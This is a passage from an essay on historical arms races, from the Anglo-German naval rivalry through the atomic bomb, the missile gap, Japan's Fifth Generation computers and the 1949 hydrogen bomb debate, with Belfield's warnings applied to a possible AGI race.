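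The Admiralty had also heard an innocent explanation. Philip Dumas, the previous attaché, later said he had told the Admiralty in August 1908 that the Germans were starting ships early to keep their shipyard workers employed. Seligmann is wary of claims made after the event, but he found a letter that Admiral John Fisher, the professional head of the navy, wrote ten days after meeting Dumas, which gives almost the same explanation. The explanation didn't reassure Fisher for long. An early start looked the same whether Germany wanted to save jobs or to overtake Britain, and Tirpitz had previously denied ordering ships early.

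### The Haldane mission and the return to the army

In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to look for a compromise. Germany was preparing another Navy Law, but was willing to limit its shipbuilding if Britain promised to stay neutral should Germany have to fight on the Continent. Britain would promise only not to join an unprovoked attack. Britain's naval lead was already secure, so it had little reason to give up its freedom to help France in exchange for a naval agreement. 1914-1918-online concludes that the talks had no chance of success, since neither side would accept a deal that left it worse off and Tirpitz could block any deal that German diplomats favoured.

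Germany was also running short of money. Britain paid for its ships with new taxes in the "People's Budget" of 1909, which set off a constitutional crisis, while the German government struggled to get new taxes through the Reichstag. Russia was rebuilding its army after losing a war to Japan in 1905. Germany passed large army bills in 1912 and 1913, and its orders for dreadnoughts fell from four a year to two, then rose to three.

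1914-1918-online counts 45 British and 26 German dreadnoughts and battlecruisers built or under construction when war broke out in August 1914. The British number is three higher than in the table, probably because it includes ships that Britain was building for Turkey and Chile and took over.

Germany therefore had 58 per cent of the British total. If one leaves out the foreign ships and those the colonies paid for, it had exactly two-thirds, the proportion Tirpitz had wanted. The British ships were generally bigger and better armed, and Britain had many more old ones. Even so, Tirpitz came fairly close to his numerical goal, but the fleet he had hoped would win concessions pushed Britain towards France and Russia instead.

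### Grey's argument and Jervis's reply

In 1908 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, wrote to King Edward VII that if the German fleet ever became superior, the German army could conquer Britain. Grey thought Germany faced no such danger, however strong the British fleet was, because "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin".

In a second memorandum for the visit, Grey wrote that Britain would have to match the German programme even without attributing any sinister motive to it. He thought the real trouble was anxiety about what relations would be like in a few years, which each new round of building made worse. He was describing the security dilemma. The king decided not to raise the subject, and when one of his officials did, the Kaiser lost his temper.

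Jervis calls the British position "half correct". British leaders were right that the German navy was aimed at Britain, but they often overlooked that Britain could seize German trade and colonies in any quarrel. This made the British navy a means of coercion, whether or not they meant it as one.

The First World War proved both men right. Britain swept German merchant ships from the oceans, helped take Germany's colonies and imposed a blockade that contributed to severe hunger. But no British fleet came near Berlin, and armies decided the war on land. Falling behind at sea was a smaller danger to Germany than to Britain, for which it could have been fatal.

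A naval agreement was difficult even between governments that wanted one, because Britain felt safe only if its navy was clearly superior, and that superiority allowed it to cut off German trade at sea. Limits on shipbuilding could have saved both sides money without removing this conflict. A treaty protecting merchant ships in wartime might have reduced it, but Britain would have had to give up the blockade, one of its main weapons.

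### Was Britain really alarmed?

Some historians think the Admiralty exaggerated the German threat to get money. In *Are Sino-US relations really comparable to the WWI-era Anglo-German rivalry*, Epstein defends the work of Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert, who argue that naval leaders considered France and Russia at least as dangerous as Germany for longer than earlier historians had believed. In this account, the Admiralty remained committed to defending a world empire and paid much attention to finance and global trade.

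Seligmann replies that it is hard to see what threat Russia posed after Japan destroyed its fleet in 1905, or why Britain ordered 32 dreadnought battleships, all facing Germany by 1914, if it was not worried about Germany. His study of the scare offers stronger evidence, from what officials risked and what they wrote in private. The prime minister chose Reginald McKenna as navy minister in 1908 to resist naval spending, but McKenna reversed his position and was ready to resign over the new ships. One of the Sea Lords gave the same estimates of 17 and 21 German ships in a private letter to a fellow admiral who did not need persuading. An internal handbook still stated in 1913 that Germany had allotted the contracts early.

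Private interests affected the information that reached the Admiralty. H. H. Mulliner, who managed the Coventry Ordnance Works, warned the Admiralty about Krupp's expansion, and his firm stood to profit if the Admiralty believed him. A senior officer asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". Yet the Admiralty trusted Dawson of Vickers, whose firm also stood to profit. Dawson's report from Danzig was accurate, though his firm's interest may have made him quicker to see a threat.

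Fear of invasion was also serious. *The Recall of the Legions* (Morgan-Owen, 2014) describes a secret Admiralty committee that reported in December 1907. The committee thought the Germans would have "a very fair chance" of landing 80,000 men on the east coast if the British fleet was in the south and had not mobilised, even if Britain learned within about 12 hours that the troopships had sailed. That month the Admiralty was proposing to order only two large ships for the next year. The two positions are compatible because the committee was worried about where the fleet was, and the remedy was to move ships rather than build them.

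The historians therefore disagree largely about dates. According to 1914-1918-online, France and Russia, along with limited money, shaped British shipbuilding until well after 1906, and Germany became a main concern only by 1908. The British orders fit this timing, since they were still falling in 1908 and jumped in 1909.

Britain's fear could have been sincere and still excessive. In *Sea Power and Naval Strength*, a German appraisal of the naval race from about a month before the war, von Maltzahn (1914) suggested that British overreaction and miscalculation may have fuelled the race. The British did overestimate in 1909 how fast Germany could build, but Germany's published programme was reason enough for Britain to order more than two ships a year.

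British officials did not all agree about German intentions either. In a memorandum of January 1907, Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office argued that Britain should firmly resist German expansion. He thought the danger to Britain was the same whether Germany was seeking dominance or drifting without a clear plan. According to the website Classics of Strategy, Grey called the memorandum "most valuable", while Thomas Sanderson, the former head of the Foreign Office, wrote a rebuttal. Because Crowe's argument hardly depended on Germany's intentions, little that Germany said could reassure him.

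### Why did Germany build?

German leaders were also afraid, and many expected the Royal Navy to destroy their ships in harbour without warning, as it had attacked the Danes at Copenhagen in 1807. They had some reason to, since Fisher suggested such an attack to the king, who rejected it. But this fear cannot explain why Germany decided to build a large fleet, because Britain would have had little reason to attack a small coastal navy. It could explain why Germany found it hard to stop building partway through.

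Fear for trade and colonies is a more plausible motive, and the Kaiser said publicly in 1908 that the fleet was there to protect them. But protecting them would have required cruisers that could operate far from home, and Tirpitz concentrated on battleships for the North Sea, where they could threaten Britain. His choice can be defended as deterrence, since threatening Britain close to home might have protected German interests everywhere. But his private aims went beyond protection, as he wanted Britain to concede Germany a larger place in the world.

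The timing also counts against fear as the main motive. German orders rose from two to four between 1906 and 1908, while British orders fell from three to two. This should have reassured a government worried mainly about the British navy. Britain's agreements with France and Russia may have cancelled out that reassurance, because many Germans believed the three countries were encircling them. But when Germany became more afraid of Russia, it ordered fewer battleships and gave priority to its army, treating the army, but not the battle fleet, as essential to its survival.

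Grey made a similar point in the House of Commons in 1909, saying that a strong navy would increase Germany's prestige and influence but was not a matter of life and death for Germany, as it was for Britain. Prestige is also central to Murray's explanation in *The Struggle for Recognition in International Relations*. She argues that as Germany grew less certain of its standing, it clung to the marks of a world power, of which battleships were the most visible. In her account, Germany's fear of not being recognised kept the race going and made agreement impossible, despite repeated British attempts to reach one.

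Murray also attributes the race to fear, but to fear for status rather than fear of attack. Inspection and arms limits can ease fear of attack, but a country anxious about its status may feel humiliated by a treaty that fixes it in second place. This helps explain why German leaders kept refusing limits that would have saved them money. Murray's explanation is harder to test than the others because Tirpitz valued status both for itself and as a way to gain colonies and trade.

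Domestic politics in Germany mattered too. The historian Eckart Kehr argued in 1930 that the fleet depended on a bargain in which industrialists got naval contracts, Prussian landowners got tariffs on imported grain, and both united against the socialists. Volker Berghahn extended this argument in 1971, presenting the fleet as a way to strengthen the monarchy against parliament. The programme's design supports him. According to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, Tirpitz wanted 61 large ships by the 1920s, with automatic replacement after 25 years (later 20) and no parliamentary control over naval purchases.

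Domestic interests explain the rigidity of Germany's naval programme better than its focus on Britain, because shipyards would have profited from other kinds of warship. These interests were also divided over the navy, as the landowners who accepted the fleet resisted the taxes needed to pay for it, and the army had its own supporters. In Britain, the Liberals' domestic priorities held shipbuilding back until the naval scare of 1909 overrode them. After that, arms firms, newspapers and popular navy leagues in both countries made the race harder to slow down.

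### Had the race ended before the war?

1914-1918-online says the race was decided almost as soon as it began and did not cause the decision for war in 1914. By then diplomats had learned to set the naval question aside. The July crisis began in the Balkans, and German generals were worried about the growth of the Russian army. Both navies were still ordering dreadnoughts, but Germany had stopped trying to match the British increase.

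The race affected who fought whom. Britain had relied increasingly on France to guard the Mediterranean so that it could concentrate its own fleet against Germany in the North Sea. This left France's northern coast exposed, and on 2 August 1914 the British cabinet promised to protect that coast if the German fleet attacked it. Germany offered to stay out of the Channel if Britain remained neutral, so the promise alone need not have led to war. The invasion of Belgium persuaded most of the ministers who were still hesitating, but years of naval rivalry had already made it hard for them to imagine standing aside while Germany defeated France.

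## Were the feared rivals really racing?

In 1909 Germany was building battleships, though more slowly than the Admiralty feared. In some later races the rival was hardly competing, or was competing at something else. Allied scientists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared a German one. American strategists called for more missiles because they thought the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds. In the 1980s the American and British governments paid for research on intelligent computers after Japan announced a plan to build them.

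### The fear of a German bomb

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction five years earlier and kept the idea secret, so he quickly saw what Germany might do with the discovery. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. They warned that a new, extremely powerful kind of bomb was conceivable, that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that scientists in Berlin were repeating American uranium experiments.

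This was evidence of German interest, not of a German bomb programme. But Germany had a strong chemical industry and one of the world's best physicists, Werner Heisenberg. In 1940 it captured Norway's heavy-water plant and a large stock of Belgian uranium. That spring Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. They thought the only defence against such a weapon was the threat to retaliate with another.

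The letter had little effect at first. Roosevelt set up a committee, which began with $6,000 for research. He approved a serious effort only in October 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP.

By then Germany was close to giving up on an atomic bomb. Early in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb could not affect the war and handed most of its uranium research to a civilian council. In June Heisenberg and his colleagues briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) gives three reasons why no full programme followed. Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, which was too long to matter. The materials and workers were needed for other weapons. Heisenberg also could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not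 ignite the atmosphere. The last reason comes from Speer's memoirs, but the first two are enough to explain the decision without it.

That same summer the US Army took charge of the American project, so the Americans began in earnest just as the Germans dropped out. German physicists kept trying to build a small reactor but never achieved a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team had managed in Chicago in December 1942. The Germans do not seem to have worried about an Allied bomb. When British officers secretly recorded ten captured German scientists in August 1945, the news of Hiroshima astonished them.

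British intelligence had largely concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large bomb programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted proof. He had set up a mission, code-named Alsos, to follow the Allied armies and look for German nuclear research. In Strasbourg in November 1944, the mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues and found that Germany had neither a bomb nor a working reactor. In April 1945 the mission found the last German reactor experiment in a cave in the village of Haigerloch.

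### Why the work went on

If fear of Germany had been the only motive, the project could have slowed down that winter, but it sped up. The officials in charge had been considering other uses for some time. In May 1943 the committee supervising the project discussed a first target and favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk in the Pacific. Its members reasoned that the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode.

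Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, heard of another purpose over dinner in March 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he wrote in 1985, he recalled Groves saying that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets, though he admitted he was not quoting Groves exactly. By March 1945, money was also a concern. The project had cost nearly $2 billion, and James Byrnes, a senior official, warned Roosevelt that failure would bring a harsh investigation by Congress.

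Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler. Miller (2005), in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*, quotes him as saying that he never envisaged using the bomb, "not even against the Germans". He soon doubted that Germany could build one but, according to *Joseph Rotblat*, he stayed because he could not rule out a German shortcut. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds.

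Rotblat later asked why so few others did the same. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

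The authorities also made sure that nobody could follow Rotblat's example. The head of security at Los Alamos had a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He easily disproved the accusation, but still had to promise not to discuss his reasons for leaving. Instead, he told people that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

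But secrecy cannot explain most of the scientists' decisions to stay. Rotblat began to have doubts as evidence grew that the war in Europe would end before the bomb was ready, and anyone who followed the news could see that evidence. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the scientists kept working. Robert Wilson, who led a research group at Los Alamos, said decades later that he could not understand why he had not stopped then. In July Szilard and about 70 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender, but the petition never reached him.

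Fear of Germany explains why many scientists joined the Manhattan Project and why the work was so urgent in 1942, but not why they finished it. By 1945 the project's leaders wanted to end the war with Japan, justify the large cost of the work and impress the Soviet Union, a future rival.

### Five hundred bombers, then five hundred missiles

American fears of Soviet missiles grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. In July 1955 American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bison bombers, which seemed able to reach the United States. Air Force analysts assumed about twice as many existed. They estimated the Bison factory's output from its floor space and assumed a second factory would be built. A 1956 estimate put the Soviet long-range bomber force at up to 500 within four or five years.

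CIA economists found the error by reading the tail numbers in photographs. They saw planes with numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently making bombers in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed batches of ten. According to Belfield, the Soviets built only 93.

The journalist Fred Kaplan traces the number 500 to an assumption about Soviet aims, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA histories. Analysts believed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American bases and cities, and calculated that it would need about 500 bombers to do so. The Soviets tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In Kaplan's account, the Air Force then replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the 500.

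A footnote in the 1958 estimate *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, published in the US State Department's historical records, supports him. Analysts wrote that the Soviets could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. In the footnote, they explained that they had chosen these numbers "arbitrarily" to measure what Soviet industry could do, rather than to predict what it would do. People largely ignored this distinction in the public debate.

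A panel of outside experts under H. Rowan Gaither had meanwhile raised the alarm at the White House. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, its work was one of several studies of fallout shelters that the government ordered in April 1957. More than ninety people took part, and the panel presented its findings on 7 November, a month after Sputnik. The *Gaither Report* (1957) warned that by 1959 America's bombers might be "almost completely vulnerable" to a Soviet missile attack, and called the next two years critical. A press account in the CIA's files says the panel wanted an extra $19 billion for weapons and $25 billion for civil defence over five years. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production reprinted the report in 1976 with an introductory letter that ranked it among the most influential documents in modern American strategy.

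The danger was real in principle. Most American nuclear weapons depended on bombers at known bases, and analysts thought about 100 missiles could destroy nearly all of those bases. Even a small chance that the Soviets were building missiles quickly was therefore enough to cause alarm.

### Looking for missiles that were not there

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and he liked to say it was turning them out "like sausages". In June CIA analysts accepted the claim of mass production as fact. A CIA history in Bird and Bird's collection compares a joint estimate by American intelligence agencies, approved in February 1960, with the numbers later analysis established.

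| Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number | Air Force forecast | Forecast by most agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

There were already signs that the estimates of Soviet missiles were too high. A panel of experts had expected the Soviets to carry out 30 to 40 ICBM tests by the summer of 1959, but counted only 25. CIA analysts calculated that deploying 500 missiles on the expected schedule might take up to 500,000 construction workers, but could find no trace of them. Still, proving that the missiles did not exist would have required searching everywhere they might be. American U-2 spy planes had not photographed most of those places, so the analysts could blame the lack of evidence on the lack of photographs.

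In August 1960 the agencies gave up trying to agree. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, another estimate in the State Department's records, contains three forecasts for mid-1963. The Army and Navy thought a force of 200 launchers was most likely, the director of the CIA thought 400, and the Air Force thought 700. The Air Force argued from Soviet history and doctrine that the Kremlin must be seeking military superiority.

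Each service's forecast suited its budget interests. A large Soviet missile force would justify more American missiles and bombers, which the Air Force would operate, and the Air Force gave higher numbers than the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money. The Army and Navy forecasts were closer to the truth but still too high, so self-interest explains why the forecasts differed better than it explains why they were all too high. Arms makers and politicians also pressed for higher estimates. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made the Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. Symington, who had presidential ambitions, took the complaint to the director of the CIA.

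Satellites settled the argument over the missile gap. In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, said the gap was a hoax. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) show that the agency was already lowering its estimate in May, from 150 Soviet launchers to between 50 and 100. By September most intelligence agencies had settled on 10 to 25.

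Daniel Ellsberg, a strategist at RAND, an Air Force research contractor, recalled the 1961 estimate as "exactly four" Soviet ICBMs at Plesetsk, against about forty American ones. Belfield follows him and dates this to June, but the June estimate was still 50 to 100. Even in September, analysts had not confirmed any launchers at Plesetsk and thought it might have as few as two, or four or more, according to the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). Ellsberg's figure fits the later count better than the documents of the time, but either way the United States was ahead.

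The Air Force still disagreed. It claimed the Soviets had 50 launchers, arguing partly that Moscow's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". It was inferring missiles from Soviet behaviour, as analysts had earlier inferred them from Soviet aims.

### Had the Soviet Union chosen not to race?

Ellsberg thought the small number of missiles discredited the belief that the Soviets were bent on conquest, as Hitler had been. They had not tried to build many more in the three or four years since their first test, although they could have, and those years were their only chance of disarming the United States.

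The Soviet Union was competing in missiles, but it had not made the dash for a first strike that the Gaither panel feared. The US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives a practical reason. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful but too cumbersome to deploy widely, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to build only a few while they developed a smaller one. They also had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. By mid-1963, the Soviet Union had 91 ICBM launchers.

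Khrushchev boasted of missiles the Soviet Union did not have, and his boasts contributed to the American missile buildup. The usual account of the security dilemma leaves out this kind of bluffing. A weaker state may exaggerate its strength to deter an attack, and a stronger state that believes the claim may arm in response.

### A thousand missiles

John Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a supposed missile gap favouring the Soviet Union. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, spent his first three weeks in office investigating it. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Robert McNamara*, he recalled finding that "the gap was in our favor". After he told reporters, the Republican leader in the Senate asked for the election to be held again.

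The discovery did not stop the build-up. The American general in charge of the nuclear bombers and missiles wanted 10,000 of the new Minuteman ICBMs. The Air Force reduced his request to 3,000, and McNamara recommended 1,000. In his speech on *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), McNamara listed 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers.

McNamara later explained that new missiles took about seven years to design and deploy. He did not know what the Soviets would want by then, so he planned for the most they could build. "Now, we were wrong," he said, because they built less. He had repeated the mistake of the 1958 estimate by treating a possible Soviet force as the one to prepare for. Politics also mattered. The journalist David Halberstam reported that some White House advisers thought 450 missiles would be enough, but McNamara doubted that Congress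 would accept so few.

McNamara believed that the American surplus eventually provoked a massive Soviet build-up. It may have contributed, but the analysts who concluded in September 1961 that there was no missile gap already believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers as soon as practical. If they were right, the American surplus can explain only how far the Soviets went beyond that number.

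Exposing the bluff also carried a risk. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, gave a speech that let Moscow know Washington had seen through it. Belfield suggests that this humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. The link is speculative, but the Soviet Union had few ICBMs and hundreds of medium-range missiles, so it had an obvious reason to move some of the medium-range ones closer to the United States.

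### Japan's thinking machines

The next scare was mainly about trade. In October 1981 Japanese officials and engineers told a conference in Tokyo that they intended to build a "fifth generation" of computers within ten years. Earlier generations had used valves, then transistors, then microchips. The new machines were meant to draw conclusions from stores of knowledge, understand ordinary language and use many processors at once.

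Foreigners took the plan seriously because Japanese firms had already won much of the world car market and were overtaking American makers of memory chips. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that knowledge would become the new source of national wealth and that Japan was about to seize the lead. Congress and the British government were receptive to the warning.

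| Programme | Period | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | ¥54 billion, or about $400 million |
| Strategic Computing Initiative (United States) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion |
| Alvey Programme (Britain) | 1983–1987 | £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million |

The American response thus cost more than twice as much as the project that had caused the alarm. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the programme and promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots and the Navy a system for managing battles. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman found that DARPA officials had wanted such a programme for their own reasons, and that the agency's director used the Japanese threat to sell it to Congress. The Air Force had used the missile gap in a similar way.

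None of the programmes produced the thinking machines that people had hoped for or feared. The Japanese team built working parallel computers, but ordinary workstations improved so quickly that few customers wanted specialised machines, and in 1992 the Japanese government offered the software free to anyone. In the late 1980s DARPA cut back its self-driving vehicle, which had managed only to follow roads in favourable conditions. But DARPA's money advanced parallel computing and paid for research on robot vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University. Alvey strengthened British research and brought companies and universities together but did not rescue the British computer industry. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought control of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

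Unlike Germany in 1942, Japan was running the project that others feared. It had published its plans and invited foreign researchers to take part. Those who feared it wrongly assumed that a country very good at making chips would be equally good at artificial intelligence, and that its chosen method would work. This mistake did little harm because Japan was an ally and a logic-programming machine could not be used to start a war. In this case, the main cost of following Perle's rule of building when in doubt was money, some of which paid for useful research.

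### Belfield's warning

Belfield makes his argument about more dangerous technologies, mainly the atomic bomb and the missiles of the missile gap. He briefly adds the bomber gap and the Soviet biological weapons programme as other mistaken races. In both main cases, he argues, some of the cleverest and best-intentioned people of their generation believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy and helped to start a "sprint", his term for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In his view, the enemy was not sprinting, and the main effect was to bring a dangerous weapon into the world sooner. He estimates that the bomb came perhaps ten years early and ICBMs about five. Einstein later called signing the letter to Roosevelt a great mistake, though he cited the danger of a German bomb in his defence.

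Belfield worries that AI researchers will one day do the same. They might decide that an opponent has more than a 10 per cent chance of reaching AGI first, and then call for a sprint of their own. He offers them three pieces of advice.

Governments could first check whether there really is a race by watching a rival's spending, its computing facilities and whether its best researchers have stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on fission, and correctly inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb. But a rival's intentions can change faster than its facilities, and software is harder to count than missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that progress in AI is fairly easy to fake.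 An AI company or government could therefore bluff about its progress, as Khrushchev did about his missiles, and satellites would not expose the bluff.

His second piece of advice is to be wary of secrecy, because it can allow a false belief to persist. Ellsberg wrote that his security clearances had been his "undoing", because the secret estimates made him feel better informed than the sceptics. The missile gap also shows the harm done by selective leaks, since the public heard the most frightening numbers while the Army's and Navy's objections stayed in classified footnotes.

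Belfield also urges scientists not to give up their power too easily. A sprint needs experts to argue for it and do the work, so they can exert power by refusing or leaving. This power is greatest early on. When Rotblat left Los Alamos, the factories for making bomb material already existed, and his departure did not delay the project. A group of leading physicists might have had more effect, but security officers made it hard for such a group to form.

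His estimates of the time lost are the weakest part of the argument. Few governments would have spent so much on an atomic bomb in peacetime, so a delay of several years is plausible. Five years for ICBMs seems too long, since President Eisenhower had made them a top priority in 1955, two years before the missile gap, and the Soviets had 91 launchers within two years of its end. The scare affected the number of missiles the United States built more than its decision to build them.

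### Was it a mistake at the time?

Readers of Belfield's essay objected that he was judging with hindsight. In 1941 nobody in Britain or the United States could have known what Speer would decide the following year. Belfield agrees that the scientists were "arguably right" to begin, and the Bulletin article says they were "surely right".

The harm that could have come from being wrong about Hitler makes this objection stronger. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that being dominated is a loss of 1,000, a sprint is a loss of 20, and sprinting halves the chance of losing if the rival is really racing. The sprint is then worthwhile if the chance of a rival sprint is above 4 per cent. No evidence available in early 1942 could have brought a sensible estimate that low. Under Belfield's rule that people should be "highly confident" of a rival sprint before starting their own, they would have had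 to wait, and if the Germans had been building a bomb, waiting might have been fatal.

The papers that Goudsmit found in Strasbourg showed that the chance of a German bomb was close to zero, and satellite photographs later did the same for the missile gap. These findings removed the original case for each project, yet the scientists finished the bomb and McNamara ordered a thousand missiles. Belfield concedes that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one. His cases therefore make a stronger argument for checking again after a project has begun than for refusing to begin. Neither project had a set date when someone had to check whether the fear was still justified.

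### The opposite error

Another reader complained that Belfield had chosen cases that suited his argument. Belfield replied that he meant to offer a warning, not to find out whether people overestimate their rivals more often than they underestimate them. He mentions the British dreadnoughts as a possible case of accurate intelligence, although the Admiralty had greatly overestimated how many dreadnoughts Germany would have by 1912.

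The Soviet atomic bomb is the clearest example of the opposite error, underestimating a rival. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build one, largely because he believed it lacked good uranium ore. The CIA expected a bomb sooner, most likely in mid-1953 and no earlier than mid-1950. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, before analysts had confirmed the test, a CIA memorandum repeated the old forecast.

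Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had come much closer. In September 1944 they told the secretary of war that any country with good technical and scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. They were reasoning from physics that anyone could learn, while Groves relied on his low opinion of Soviet industry. People who feared a German bomb had similarly relied on their high opinion of German science. When people lacked evidence, they judged a rival by its reputation, which could lead them to overestimate or underestimate it.

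The error could also change direction within a single case. After the missile gap, American forecasters became more cautious, and the Soviet Union then built ICBMs faster than they expected. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared a decade of official forecasts with the results and found that most had been too low. He was hardly neutral, since his RAND studies in the 1950s had helped spread alarm about vulnerable bombers, but Soviet deployments support his finding. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBM launchers, about 50 percent more than the United States.

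## What happened when one side held back, or might have?

If fear alone drives a race, a state that holds back should calm its rival, and the race should slow. The missile gap is a poor test of this because the Soviet Union built few early missiles but boasted of many, so the Americans saw no restraint to respond to. Three other episodes are better tests. In 1949 scientists advised the American government not to develop the hydrogen bomb, and it overruled them. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons, and the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, and they mostly kept to the limits for more than a decade.

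### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse, which can release far more energy than the atomic bomb alone. American physicists had been considering such a weapon, which they called the Super, since 1942, but in 1949 nobody knew how to make it work. The first Soviet atomic test, that August, won the idea new supporters. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), he wrote that he believed this proposal had started the debate.

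The commission put the question to its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October. It thought that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and that there was no limit to how powerful it could be. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort, but the same report recommended more work on smaller atomic bombs for the battlefield.

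The members disagreed about what to do if the Soviet Union went ahead. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They argued that American work on it would not deter the Russians, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate answer to a Soviet Super. They also hoped to limit war "by example". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. Nobody could be sure of having such a weapon without testing it, and Fermi and Rabi thought it highly probable that the United States could detect preparations that led to a test.

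Advocates of the Super thought that getting it second would be fatal. Senator Brien McMahon wrote in *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman* that if the Russians got it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". He also found a weak point in the scientists' case, since they called the Super a wholly new order of weapon yet said that ordinary atomic bombs could answer it. By his figures, matching one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles would take about 143 atomic bombs.

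McMahon nevertheless agreed that arms races lead to war and that American cities were the most vulnerable to this weapon. By the estimates he cited, Moscow and Leningrad were the only Soviet cities that covered more than 100 square miles. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949) similarly warned that an enemy could deliver a very large bomb to an American port by ship. By the advocates' own reasoning, the United States would have been better off if neither side had the weapon than if both did. McMahon objected that a promise without inspection was "a mere paper pledge".

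### Truman's seven-minute meeting

In November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) advised that Soviet possession of the hydrogen bomb without American possession "would be intolerable", and that American restraint would not stop others from building it. Truman found this persuasive. On 31 January 1950 he met for seven minutes with the three officials he had asked for a recommendation. According to one of their assistants, he asked whether the Russians could do it, and when they nodded, he said that in that case there was no choice. His *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) announced that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

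McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, examined this decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He thought Truman was right not to renounce the weapon unilaterally, but should also have had the option of proposing a ban on hydrogen bomb tests. Each side would have detected a violation from the explosion, so the ban would not have required inspectors on Soviet soil, whom Stalin would never have allowed. Fermi and Rabi had come close to this idea. Truman's question, like Nicholson's railway memorandum, left out the case in which neither side builds.

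Bundy blamed secrecy for much of this. Even George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, did not know how many atomic bombs his country had. Bundy also blamed the hostility between the two camps, which he suspected had pushed Oppenheimer into outright opposition that was easy to reject.

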